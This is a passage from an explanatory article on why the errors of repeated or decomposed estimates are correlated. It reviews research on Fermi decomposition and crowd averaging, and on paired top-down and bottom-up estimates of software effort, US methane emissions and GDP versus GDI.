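As N grows, the last term disappears and the squared error approaches μ² + A. In the coffee-shop example with an unclear definition, A is 0.05, B is 0.04 and μ is zero. The typical error is 0.265 when averaging two answers and 0.232 when averaging ten, and it approaches 0.224 as more are added. A median or trimmed mean doesn't remove the shared error either, because adding the same amount to every answer moves the result by that amount. Information from outside the answers can reduce the shared error, and so can changing how the estimators work.

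On a single question, the shared part of the error is a fixed bias, and repeated answers may vary independently around the biased value. The shared error appears as correlation only across many questions, because answers to one question tend to be too high together and answers to another too low together. Independence among repeated answers to one question therefore doesn't mean that their average will approach the truth.

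### The effective number of estimates

The share of the error variance that lies between items is the intraclass correlation:

ρ = A ÷ (A + B)

It is also the correlation between two answers to the same question, computed across all questions. A value near 1 means that repeated answers to a question have almost the same error. A value near 0 means that nearly all the variation is among repeated answers to the same question.

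This number can be converted into a count of independent estimates. Suppose N estimates each have a variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Their sum has N variance terms and N(N − 1) covariance terms, so its variance is Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of estimates:

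N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The expression in brackets comes from survey sampling. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so interviewing twenty people in one street reveals less about a country than interviewing twenty people chosen at random. Lynn and Gabler credit Kish (1965) with using the expression to measure how much such clustering inflates the variance. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) gives this result for equally correlated experts, which is the formula above.

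| Correlation ρ | 2 estimates | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Limit (1 ÷ ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.56 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

When the errors in a hundred estimates have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them is barely more accurate than using one. Fortuna and Bertalanič's language models show correlations in roughly this range when each model answers the same Fermi questions repeatedly.

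The effective number measures the benefit of adding estimates, so it is a poor measure of their quality. Suppose A = 0.05 and B = 0.04, and the individual answers then become much noisier, raising B to 0.20. The correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.20. The effective number for ten answers rises from 1.67 to 3.57, but the squared error of their average also rises, from 0.054 to 0.070. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a change with reducing item-level error only if A falls and the combined estimate improves.

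The correlation also has to be measured between the errors rather than between the answers themselves. Two skilled estimators give similar answers partly because both are close to the truth, so a high correlation between their answers may be a good sign.

Knowing that errors are correlated doesn't always lead to better weights. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of American gross national product from four econometric models, using weights based on correlations estimated from the previous 20 forecasts. For seven of the eight pairings of variable and forecast horizon, a simple average had a smaller error than the weighted average. When correlations are high, such weights are very sensitive to small errors in the estimated correlations. A simple average is therefore often safer, even though its precision is limited.

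### Separating the decomposition from the model

The model so far treats everything that an estimator gets wrong on an item as one error. If a language model always uses Route B, its item-level error includes any mistake specific to Route B, along with gaps in its own knowledge and any confusion in the question. Finding out which of these matters requires more terms. For item j, decomposition f, model g and answer k, one can write

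e_jfgk = μ + c_j + D_jf + M_jg + I_jfg + u_jfgk

Now c_j includes only what all models and all decompositions get wrong together. The other terms separate the rest.

| Term | Error that it describes | What to do if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The same bias on every question | Measure it on questions with known answers and subtract it |
| c_j | Shared by all models and decompositions on one question | Clarify the question or obtain outside data |
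| D_jf | Specific to a decomposition, whichever model uses it | Average over decompositions |
| M_jg | Specific to a model, whichever decomposition it uses | Average over models |
| I_jfg | Specific to one model using one decomposition | Try many pairings |
| u_jfgk | Specific to a single answer | Ask the same model again |

If F decompositions and G models are fully crossed, with K answers from each pairing, and the terms are independent, the squared error of the overall average is

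μ² + V_c + V_D ÷ F + V_M ÷ G + V_I ÷ (F × G) + V_u ÷ (F × G × K)

where each V is the variance of the term with the same letter. An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Let μ be zero, and let the variances be 0.05 for the question, 0.04 for the decomposition, 0.02 for the model, 0.01 for the pairing and 0.02 for the single answer. One answer has a typical error of 0.37. With a budget of ten answers, the results are:

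| How the ten answers are spread | Typical log error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 decomposition, 10 answers | 0.35 |
| 5 models, 1 decomposition, 2 answers each | 0.31 |
| 1 model, 5 decompositions, 2 answers each | 0.29 |
| 2 models, 5 decompositions, 1 answer each | 0.27 |

Asking one model ten times barely helps, because repetition reduces only the variance of the single answer, which is 0.02 of the total 0.14. The order of the other rows depends on the invented variances. If the model's variance were larger than the decomposition's, using more models would be better. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* reports that when human experts judged correlations, adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods.

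The formula also assumes that the decompositions are really different. Five versions of Route C that all use the same number of shops have correlated D terms, so dividing V_D by five would exaggerate the benefit.

Estimating these terms requires experiments that vary the model and the decomposition separately. In one test, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each model one fixed decomposition instruction, so a difference between two answers could come from the model or the instruction. In another, they rotated five solution templates among five models across questions so that all 25 pairings occurred. This allows a fairer comparison of the templates on average, but within a team of five, each model still used only one template on any given question. Separating D_jf from M_jg would require several models to use several of the same decompositions on the same question.

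### Other sources of shared error

Routes without a common factor or a problem of definition can still omit the same quantity. Suppose the question is how much customers pay in coffee shops, including sales tax and tips. National sales figures normally exclude both, and so does an estimator who takes the $6 from a menu. If tax and tips add 15 percent to the bill, Routes A, B and C are all 13 percent too low, and comparing them won't reveal the missing correction. Ignoring the gaps between coins in a safe is a similar omission, but it makes the estimate too high. JCGM asks for a formula that contains every quantity, including corrections, that could add significant uncertainty.

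Different factors can also come from the same source. An estimator might take national sales for Route A and the number of shops for Route C from the same trade report. If the report covers only large chains, both routes give estimates that are too low, although their formulas have no factor in common. Broomell and Budescu model experts who form opinions by weighting several pieces of information and adding some random error. In their model, if two experts each rely on a single, different piece of information and add no random error, their opinions are exactly as correlated as those two pieces. Experts who have read the same reports or had the same training can therefore share errors without using the same inputs.

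Language models may share errors because they were trained on similar text. Fortuna and Bertalanič consider this a possible cause of the errors their models share, but they cannot separate it from peculiarities of the questions or mistakes in the answer key with their data. A mistake in the answer key makes accurate estimates appear to share an error, because every log error is measured against the same wrong value.

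Estimators may also avoid extreme numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people without a good sense of a very large quantity to choose a "more reasonable" number that is too small, and people without a good sense of a very small quantity to choose one that is too large. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pull towards roughly a million in all 15 of their models. Suppose this pull reduces the distance between the true value and a million, measured in orders of magnitude, by 30%. An estimator would then answer about 126 million when the true value is a billion, and about 8,000 when it is 1,000. In a test set split equally between these two kinds of question, the average error μ would be zero, because the errors of −0.9 and +0.9 orders of magnitude cancel across questions. But every answer would be wrong by a factor of about 8, and averaging more answers to the same question wouldn't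 change that.

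## Does decomposition help people, and do two decompositions beat one?

The arithmetic of errors implies that breaking a question into factors helps only when the product of the estimated factors is less uncertain than a direct guess. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, usually by asking some people the question directly and asking others to estimate its parts.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions. The easiest was to estimate the number of families in the United States, and the hardest was to estimate the number of postcards sent to a contest for Philadelphia high schools (66.5 million). Students given the decomposed version of the postcard question estimated the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of pupils who took part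 and the number of cards each participant wrote.

The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A ratio of 5 means the estimate was five times too high or five times too low. The base-10 logarithm of the ratio is the absolute value of the log error.

Three groups of students provided 13 comparisons. The decomposed version had the smaller median error in 11, tied in one and was very slightly worse in one. Decomposition made almost no difference for the number of families, where both versions were wrong by a factor of about 1.3. For the weight of tobacco the country produced in a year, 64 percent of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of decomposed ones. The postcards were difficult with either version. In one group, decomposition reduced the median error from a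 factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still too large an error for most purposes.

### Large quantities and ordinary ones

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the benefit depended on the kind of question. They re-examined 15 questions from the 1975 study and a similar 1988 study. Decomposition had helped with all nine questions whose answers were very large and uncertain, and had no overall effect on the other six.

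MacGregor and Armstrong then recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon. These people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Six of the quantities had seven or more digits, a cut-off that they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and the other four had at most four digits. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each question. The last column is the direct error divided by the decomposed error, so a number below 1 means decomposition increased the error.

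| Question (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct | Decomposed | Direct ÷ decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.54 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
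| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for the six large quantities as roughly a 20-fold improvement, which is too generous. For each question, they subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the direct one, and the median difference was 19.78. Dividing the direct ratio by the decomposed one is more natural for errors of this kind, and the geometric mean of those quotients is 4.7. This is still a large gain, but it varies a lot between questions, and only the improvements for area, accidents and wheat were statistically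 significant.

The evidence that decomposition harms estimates of ordinary quantities is weaker than the evidence that it helps with large ones. Decomposition made estimates worse on three of the four ordinary questions, but the change was statistically significant only for the question about Argentine immigrants, and estimates for the coin question improved significantly. It is fair to conclude that decomposition can backfire badly, but it is hard to tell from four examples how often it does so on ordinary questions.

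### Why car accidents improved and Argentine immigrants got worse

The spread of the answers helps explain the two extreme results. When people guessed the number of car accidents directly, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million. The true value was 24.1 million, so at least three-quarters of the guesses were too low by a factor of 16 or more. Averaging more of these guesses would have left most of the error, because most people guessed far too low. With decomposition, the middle half ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that includes the true value. Apparently, people could judge the parts without having to guess an eight-digit number directly.

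The published figures for this question are not quite consistent. If a quarter of the decomposed answers were at or below 1.2 million and another quarter at or above 63 million, the average error ratio would have to be at least 2.7, but MacGregor and Armstrong report 1.86. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, but the improvement is very large either way.

For Argentine immigrants, direct guessing worked fairly well. The middle half of the answers ran from 2,000 to 20,000, and the true value was 2,800. With decomposition, the middle half ran from 4,000 to 550,000. MacGregor and Armstrong found that the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. The middle half of the answers for each part covered one order of magnitude, the same as for the direct guess. If the errors in the parts had been independent, multiplying two parts would have given a range of about 1.4 orders of magnitude,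 and multiplying three about 1.7. The actual range was 2.1, so MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the errors were not independent.

The formula also included the US population, which the researchers had expected people to know. The median guess was wrong by a factor of almost 2, but this explains only a small part of a 47-fold error. The larger problem may have been getting from the population to the answer. With about 260 million Americans, the remaining factors must multiply to roughly 1 in 90,000, and people who lack a feel for such small fractions tend to guess too high. In another experiment, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, gave their subjects the population, since anyone making a real estimate would look it up.

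The results for athletic shoes are less dramatic but matter more for anyone who combines estimates, because decomposition helped the typical individual slightly but appears to have made the crowd's average worse. The typical individual's error ratio fell from 20 to 16. The middle half of the direct answers ran from 1 million to 100 million, a range that included the true value of 23.4 million. The middle half of the decomposed answers ran from 56 million to 690 million, so they were closer together in ratio terms, but more than three-quarters of the decomposed answers were too high. If the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale roughly approximates the crowd's average, the direct crowd was too low by a factor of 2.3 and the decomposed crowd was too high by a factor of 8.

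So giving everyone the same formula can improve individual estimates while making the group's average worse. One possible reason here is that the question was about shoes made in the US, but a formula based on the number of Americans counts the shoes they buy, including imports.

### Conditions for using a decomposition

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend decomposing only if people are very uncertain about the target and the target is likely to have seven or more digits. They suggest a pretest with 20 people to check whether the target is likely to be that large. If it is, the next step is to compare how much answers vary for the target estimated directly, for the parts, and for the total calculated from the parts. If the direct answers vary less, it is better to keep them.

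They checked the parts for six of their ten questions. Only the wheat question met every condition, and decomposition cut its error from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7. The questions about the coin and the presidents also had parts that were easier to estimate than the whole, but people already knew the answers quite well, so there was little to gain. The circulation of *TV Guide* was a large number whose parts were no easier to estimate, and decomposition didn't help.

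People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a decomposition has worked. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. Those who used a decomposition expected 33 percent and achieved 9 percent. They were a little less overconfident, but they didn't feel more certain on the questions where the method had helped them most.

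In both the 1975 and the 1994 experiments, the researchers supplied only one decomposition per question, so the failure on Argentine immigrants shows only that one formula failed. A formula that avoided the US population might have done better. In a very small test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students devised their own decompositions of two questions and 11 others received decompositions. The students who devised their own did worse on both questions, although the differences were not statistically significant.

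### Groups that work out their own decomposition

A much larger set of experiments let people choose the formula together. For *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 people in Argentina across three studies. Participants first answered eight questions alone. Most then joined four-person chatrooms, where they had five minutes to discuss each of four questions, before answering all eight alone again.

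Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked, for example, how many goals there were at the 2014 World Cup (171) and how many steps there are inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires (206). The largest answer was the length of an underground line, 10,800 metres. None of the answers is a large quantity by the 1994 definition, so decomposing them would go against MacGregor and Armstrong's rule.

In Study 1, 125 groups received no instructions on method. Ten raters scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for how far the group had broken the problem down, and separately for how far it had combined its members' first guesses. Conversations with more decomposition tended to end in more accurate answers. The correlation between the decomposition score and the error was −0.20 (95 percent confidence interval −0.31 to −0.10), which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in error. The groups that mainly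 decomposed had not started with better individual guesses than the others, and longer conversations were not clearly more accurate, so neither starting accuracy nor length is likely to explain the correlation. But the groups chose their own method, so other differences between them could still matter.

Two conversations about the Obelisk show that a group's final estimate can reveal little about its method. In one, the members swapped guesses that ranged from 75 to 400 and settled on 250. In the other, they used a decomposition, comparing the monument to a building of 20 floors with 15 steps each, which makes 300 steps. They also settled on 250, because someone had a hunch that 300 was too many.

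In Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned 60 groups either to break the problem into smaller estimates or to share and combine their first guesses. Groups that decomposed had smaller errors, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 0.26, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The main test was just significant (p = 0.039), but the confidence interval for the effect, −0.09 to 0.61, included zero. The test also treated 129 conversations as independent, although many came from the same groups. This evidence favours decomposition, but it is much weaker than the word "causal" might suggest.

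In Study 3, all 160 participants were told to decompose the questions. Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, writing their reasoning in an empty chatroom. Afterwards, those who had worked in groups made smaller individual errors, again with d = 0.26 but with an interval from 0.07 to 0.44. People in groups used phrases such as "too much" and "too little" more often, and more of this language was associated with lower error. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that members correct each other's intermediate guesses, which seems plausible. But Study 3 had no groups that discussed the questions without decomposing them, so we can't tell whether decomposition in particular works better in groups or whether talking to other people helps in general.

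All three studies are about whether to decompose. The researchers didn't assign different formulas or compare the ones that groups chose. Four people who check one formula may catch a bad factor, but they still produce only one estimate, and any mistake in the formula that they all miss affects it fully.

### Two formulas for one question

Averaging two estimates helps most when they err in opposite directions. Suppose two decompositions have log errors of +0.6 and +0.2. Their average is off by 0.4, the same as the expected error from picking one of the two at random. If the errors are +0.6 and −0.2, the average is off by only 0.2. Psychologists call this case bracketing, because the two estimates lie on either side of the truth. A second decomposition is more useful the more likely it is to produce bracketing, provided it isn't much less accurate than the first.

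Averaging in a bad second estimate can easily make the result worse. For Argentine immigrants, a typical direct guess was about 5 times too high and a typical decomposed one was about 47 times too high. Their geometric mean would have been about 15 times too high.

There is little experimental evidence on using two explicit formulas. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993), in *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*, had each subject assess three quantities directly and through two decompositions. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, decomposition was more accurate than direct estimation for all three, including the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. All three true values had at least eight digits, so the result fits their rule about large quantities. But it only compares decomposition with direct estimation. Testing the value of the second formula would require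 comparing the average of the two with each one alone.

MacGregor's 2001 chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* nevertheless recommends applying several decompositions to the same problem and resolving the results into a single estimate. The closest experiment in MacGregor and Armstrong's review is a 1991 study by MacGregor and Lichtenstein, in which people estimated a quantity by two methods and then revised their answer after considering both. The revised answers generally fell between the two, so people were roughly averaging. This finding doesn't show whether the revised answers were more accurate than a second attempt with the same method would have been.

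The trainee teachers described earlier who switched strategies made fewer errors, but they switched between problems rather than solving the same problem in two ways. The recommendation to use several decompositions therefore rests mainly on the general case for averaging and the assumption that different formulas lead to different errors.

### Second guesses from new premises

Experiments on second guesses test part of that assumption. *Measuring the Crowd Within* (Vul and Pashler, 2008) showed that averaging two guesses by the same person can improve accuracy, just as averaging different people's guesses does.

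Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second guess differ more from their first. Their method, dialectical bootstrapping, asks people to assume that their first answer was wrong, consider which of their assumptions might have misled them, and then make a new estimate. In the test, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events (Bownds, 2009, *How to enhance the wisdom of one*). The British Psychological Society reports that averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percent with this method and by 0.3 percent among control participants, who guessed twice without it. Of the students who used the method, 72 percent benefited.

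The size of that advantage is disputed. Control participants could repeat their first answer, and an identical second answer can't improve the average. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data with measures unaffected by how often people repeat themselves, and the difference between the two conditions disappeared. They suggested that people may partly know when they can't improve on their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended the method in their reply and cited White and Antonakis among the studies in which averaging one's own estimates increased accuracy. The two teams disagree about whether the special instructions add anything.

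*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024) compared Herzog and Hertwig's instructions with a Fermi-style method. The 285 online participants made two estimates of facts about animals, such as how long a tiger lives or how much a zebra's brain weighs. For the second estimate, one group received those instructions and a control group received no method. The Fermi group thought of two similar animals, estimated the quantity for each, and used those figures to re-estimate the original. Half of each group could see their first answers. The Fermi method resembles the known-reference template for the coffee-shop market rather than a formula that multiplies factors, so the experiment tests decomposition as defined here only indirectly.

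The gains were small, and which method appeared better depended on how they were averaged across participants. With ordinary averages, the Fermi instructions did better. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 2.6 percent for people who saw their first answers and by 3.9 percent for those who did not, while Herzog and Hertwig's instructions did about as well as no method. With trimmed averages, which limit the influence of the highest and lowest fifth of participants, the Fermi gains shrank to 0.3 and 1.0 percent, and Herzog and Hertwig's instructions gained about 1.5 percent. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in either analysis.

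Gomilsek and colleagues also counted how often the two guesses bracketed the truth, with one too high and the other too low. This measures more directly whether new premises change a person's errors. Among people who couldn't see their first answers, the guesses bracketed the truth on about 12 percent of items with no method, 14 percent with the Fermi instructions and 20 percent with Herzog and Hertwig's. Two unbiased guesses with independent errors would bracket it about half the time.

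If the errors are normally distributed around zero, these percentages imply that a person's two errors have a correlation of about 0.93 with no method, 0.90 with the Fermi instructions and 0.82 with the instructions to question the first answer. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, two guesses are then equivalent to about 1.04, 1.05 and 1.10 independent ones. These figures are only approximate because people in this experiment tended to overestimate, which also puts both guesses on the same side of the true value. Still, thinking again from new premises seems to make a person's errors a little less alike while leaving most of the shared error in place.

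In all six conditions, averaging one participant's first guess with another participant's first guess beat averaging it with the first participant's second guess more often than the reverse, by 5 to 9 percentage points.

The advantage of asking others may be greatest for people who are already good at a task. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Among untrained participants, averaging a person's own answers improved accuracy, and averaging across people improved it more. In a second experiment, participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback and became much more accurate. Each person's answers then varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, but averaging across people still did.

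## What happens when one real quantity is estimated both top-down and bottom-up?

Psychologists have rarely asked people to estimate one quantity with two formulas and compared the results, but software companies, atmospheric scientists and government statisticians have each estimated a single quantity in two ways as part of their work. In some cases, a later measurement or revision showed which estimate was further off.

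### Software projects

A company bidding for a software project has to estimate how many hours it will take. Working bottom-up, estimators divide the project into activities such as design, programming and testing, estimate each one and add up the hours. Working top-down, they compare the whole project with similar ones the company has finished. This method resembles the known-reference template more than it does Route A for the coffee-shop market.

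In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams at the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy estimate the effort for two real projects from their written specifications. Each team had an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Four teams estimated Project A bottom-up and Project B top-down, and the other three did the reverse.

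| Project | Actual hours | Bottom-up estimates | Top-down estimates | Average error, bottom-up | Average error, top-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,340 | 1,054; 1,152; 1,496; 1,920 | 540; 1,500; 2,200 | 23% | 45% |
| B | 766 | 760; 1,070; 1,168 | 860; 960; 1,344; 1,600 | 31% | 55% |

Bottom-up did better on both projects, but the top-down teams varied widely. Two of them remembered similar projects and how many hours those had taken, and both were off by only 12 percent. The other five were off by 67 percent on average, including two that remembered a similar project but not its hours. One of the two successful teams was off by 40 percent when it worked bottom-up, so general estimating skill doesn't fully explain their success. Two teams are a very small sample, though. The comparison also slightly favoured bottom-up, because those teams had 90 minutes instead of 60 and most participants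 had little practice with top-down estimation.

Jørgensen also cites a master's thesis by Moløkken that found the opposite, with top-down estimates more accurate and bottom-up ones more over-optimistic. Jørgensen suggests that people who list activities forget some of them or allow too little time for surprises. Most estimates in Jørgensen's own experiment were too high, so forgetting a few activities may have made the bottom-up teams' estimates more accurate.

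Agreement between the two methods would have been misleading on Project B. The bottom-up estimates average 999 hours and the top-down ones 1,191. (Jørgensen's text gives the second figure as 1,091, but this doesn't match the individual estimates.) The averages differ by a factor of 1.2, but they are 30 and 55 percent too high. Both projects were smaller than the company's usual ones, and Jørgensen thinks that uncertain estimators may have shifted their estimates towards the amount of work they were used to. This bias can affect bottom-up estimates of single activities as well as top-down estimates of whole projects, so comparing the methods wouldn't reveal it.

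The methods also overlapped. Most teams that couldn't find a useful comparison started estimating the programming work directly, which is a partial bottom-up estimate, and then settled on a total by gut feeling. Jørgensen's *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, a second analysis of the same recordings, found that about 80 percent of the discussion in which teams set numbers contained no explanation of where the numbers came from. Both methods may therefore have relied on the same intuition.

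Breaking the work down didn't make people more realistic about their uncertainty either. Jørgensen's teams gave a minimum and a maximum for each project and, on average, put the chance that the true figure would fall within that range at 86 percent. It fell within the range for three of the seven estimates made with each method, bottom-up and top-down.

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, found the same problem among advanced programming students, who estimated how long they would work on whole projects and on subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1 percent tails of the students' estimated distributions, and splitting the task made no difference. Training in estimation didn't help, but a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits did. Splitting a project doesn't widen the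 range if the estimator overlooks the same kinds of delay in every part.

### Methane from oil and gas

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates methane emissions from oil and gas bottom-up. It counts wells and other equipment, then multiplies each count by an emission factor, the average amount of methane one unit releases. Other researchers work top-down. They measure methane in the air from aircraft or satellites, use a model of the wind to work out which emissions would explain the readings, and separate out emissions from other sources, such as landfills and cattle.

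Measured methane emissions in the US usually exceed the official inventory. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions* (Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues, 2021) reports that recent syntheses of field measurements put emissions at about 1.5 to 2 times the inventory. A later study combined aerial surveys of six producing areas with data from sites on the ground and estimated that 2.95 percent of the gas produced leaks into the air, compared with the EPA's figure of 1.01 percent (Connecticut Public, 2024). The latest national comparison (Estrada, 2026) uses satellite readings from 2019 to 2024 and puts methane from all human sources 34 percent above the EPA inventory, and methane from oil and gas 64 percent above it.

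The gap is much larger in the main producing regions. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from an aircraft over parts of 12 oil and gas basins that account for 70 percent of onshore production outside Alaska and Hawaii. It estimated that oil and gas operations there emit about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times the EPA's figure of 1.6 million for the same areas.

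The EPA attributes another 6.1 million tonnes to the areas the aircraft didn't cover, which account for only 30 percent of production. That brings its onshore total to 7.7 million tonnes, almost the same as the aircraft's figure for the measured regions alone. Someone who compared those two numbers without checking which areas they covered would think the methods agreed. The EPA's figures imply that 0.4 percent of the gas escapes in the measured regions and 3.6 percent elsewhere. MacKay and colleagues suspect that the methods disagree because the EPA's emission factors don't suit every basin.

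The EPA figures are for 2020, but the flights took place in 2023. MacKay and colleagues consider it unlikely that emissions changed enough in three years to explain such a large gap. The EPA's press office raised a similar timing mismatch with Gizmodo about readings from MethaneSAT, a satellite the Environmental Defense Fund launched in 2024. Matching the periods more closely has become harder because the EPA has failed to release its annual inventory two years in a row, according to *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026). The university has produced its own inventory.

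### Why rare large leaks matter

An inventory based on averages can easily miss emissions from a small number of faulty sites. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sites each release 1 kilogram of methane an hour and the other ten each release 200. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. If researchers measure 30 sites chosen at random, they have a 74 percent chance of missing all ten large leaks. They would then set the emission factor at 1 and estimate a total of 1,000, a third of the true figure. If the sample includes one large leak, the estimate is about 7,600, which is far too high. The errors would average out over many such surveys, but most single surveys would give too low a figure.

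Real leaks can be much larger than those in this example. According to National Herald's *Satellite analysis identifies US as ‘super-emitters’ of planet-heating methane*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles identified 1,097 methane plumes from oil and gas sources in three basins between January 2025 and June 2026. The largest source, a gas processing facility in Louisiana, released an average of 1.56 tonnes of methane an hour.

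Sites can also leak only occasionally. Project Canary (2026), which sells emissions-monitoring services, analysed continuous readings from 940 production facilities. Emissions were above a site's normal level in only about 4 percent of 15-minute periods, but those periods accounted for about 41 percent of emissions. A short visit at a random time would usually miss them. The company also found that sources above 100 kilograms an hour contributed only 10 to 20 percent of the total, so the largest leaks may explain less of the gap than the Louisiana facility suggests. However, its data cover production sites, not processing plants.

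Measurements from the air have the opposite problem. MacKay and colleagues' flights each lasted about two hours, always in daylight, and their annual figure assumes constant emissions. If maintenance that releases gas happens mainly during the day, that figure will be too high.

The two methods also share some inputs. To estimate oil and gas emissions, MacKay and colleagues subtract an estimate of other emissions that relies partly on bottom-up inventories. If those inventories understate methane from landfills, the oil and gas figure will be too high. Such an error can't explain much of the gap, because other sources make up only about 1 million of the 8.9 million tonnes measured. Doubling that estimate would still leave oil and gas emissions at more than four times the EPA's figure.

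Estrada's satellite estimate has a closer link to the inventory, because the calculation starts from the EPA's figures and adjusts them to fit the readings. In simplified form, the result for a region is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (emissions implied by the readings alone) + (1 − w) × (emissions in the inventory)

The weight on the readings, w, is larger where they are more informative. Suppose the readings alone imply 20 units, the inventory has 10, and w is 0.7. The estimate is then 17, so the gap is 70 percent instead of 100. If w is 0.1, the estimate is 11 and the methods appear to agree, mainly because the inventory gets 90 percent of the weight. Using the inventory as a starting point usually narrows the gap, so it is unlikely to explain the 64 percent difference.

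### National output

Statisticians estimate a country's output in two ways that usually agree closely. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending on the goods and services the country produces. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up the wages, profits, taxes and other income and costs from producing them. Every purchase is income for someone, so the totals should be equal. Both methods add up components, so neither is top-down in the sense used so far, but they rely on largely different records.

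In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates both gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income (GDI). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, GDP draws on surveys of retailers and service companies, as well as trade data, while GDI draws on employers' wage records, company financial reports and tax collections. The gap between them has averaged 0.8 percent of GDP since 1947 and has never exceeded 2.7 percent. That would be negligible for a Fermi estimate, but it matters here because the economy typically grows by only about 2 percent a year, so a small error in the level can make a decline look like growth.

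For example, figures published in December 2008 showed GDP rising by 0.8 percent between the last quarter of 2007 and the third quarter of 2008, while GDI fell by 0.3 percent. The figures available in May 2025 showed both falling by 0.4 percent over the same period. The committee that dates US recessions considered the reported fall in GDI when it decided that the economy had peaked at the end of 2007. It also noted that payroll employment had fallen, but this wasn't a fully independent check because GDI relies on employers' wage records.

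GDI isn't generally more reliable than GDP. BLS compares how much BEA later revises the growth rates, ignoring direction. For 1993 to 2013, revisions averaged 1.25 percentage points for GDP, 1.49 for GDI and 1.07 for the mean of the two. For 1999 to 2022, they averaged 1.26 for GDP, 1.91 for GDI and 1.29 for the mean, which was slightly worse than GDP alone. Across 33 such comparisons, the mean usually had smaller revisions than either measure when the revisions to GDP and GDI differed by less than 0.4 points, and GDP alone usually had the smallest when they differed by more. Revisions are only a partial guide to accuracy, since an error that BEA never corrects doesn't appear in them.

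Close agreement between the first estimates is also weak evidence. *The Discrepancy Between Expenditure- and Income-Side Estimates of US Output* (Cleveland Fed, 2023) reports that the size of the initial gap doesn't predict its size after revisions, and that the gap doesn't shrink much, on average, as more data arrive.

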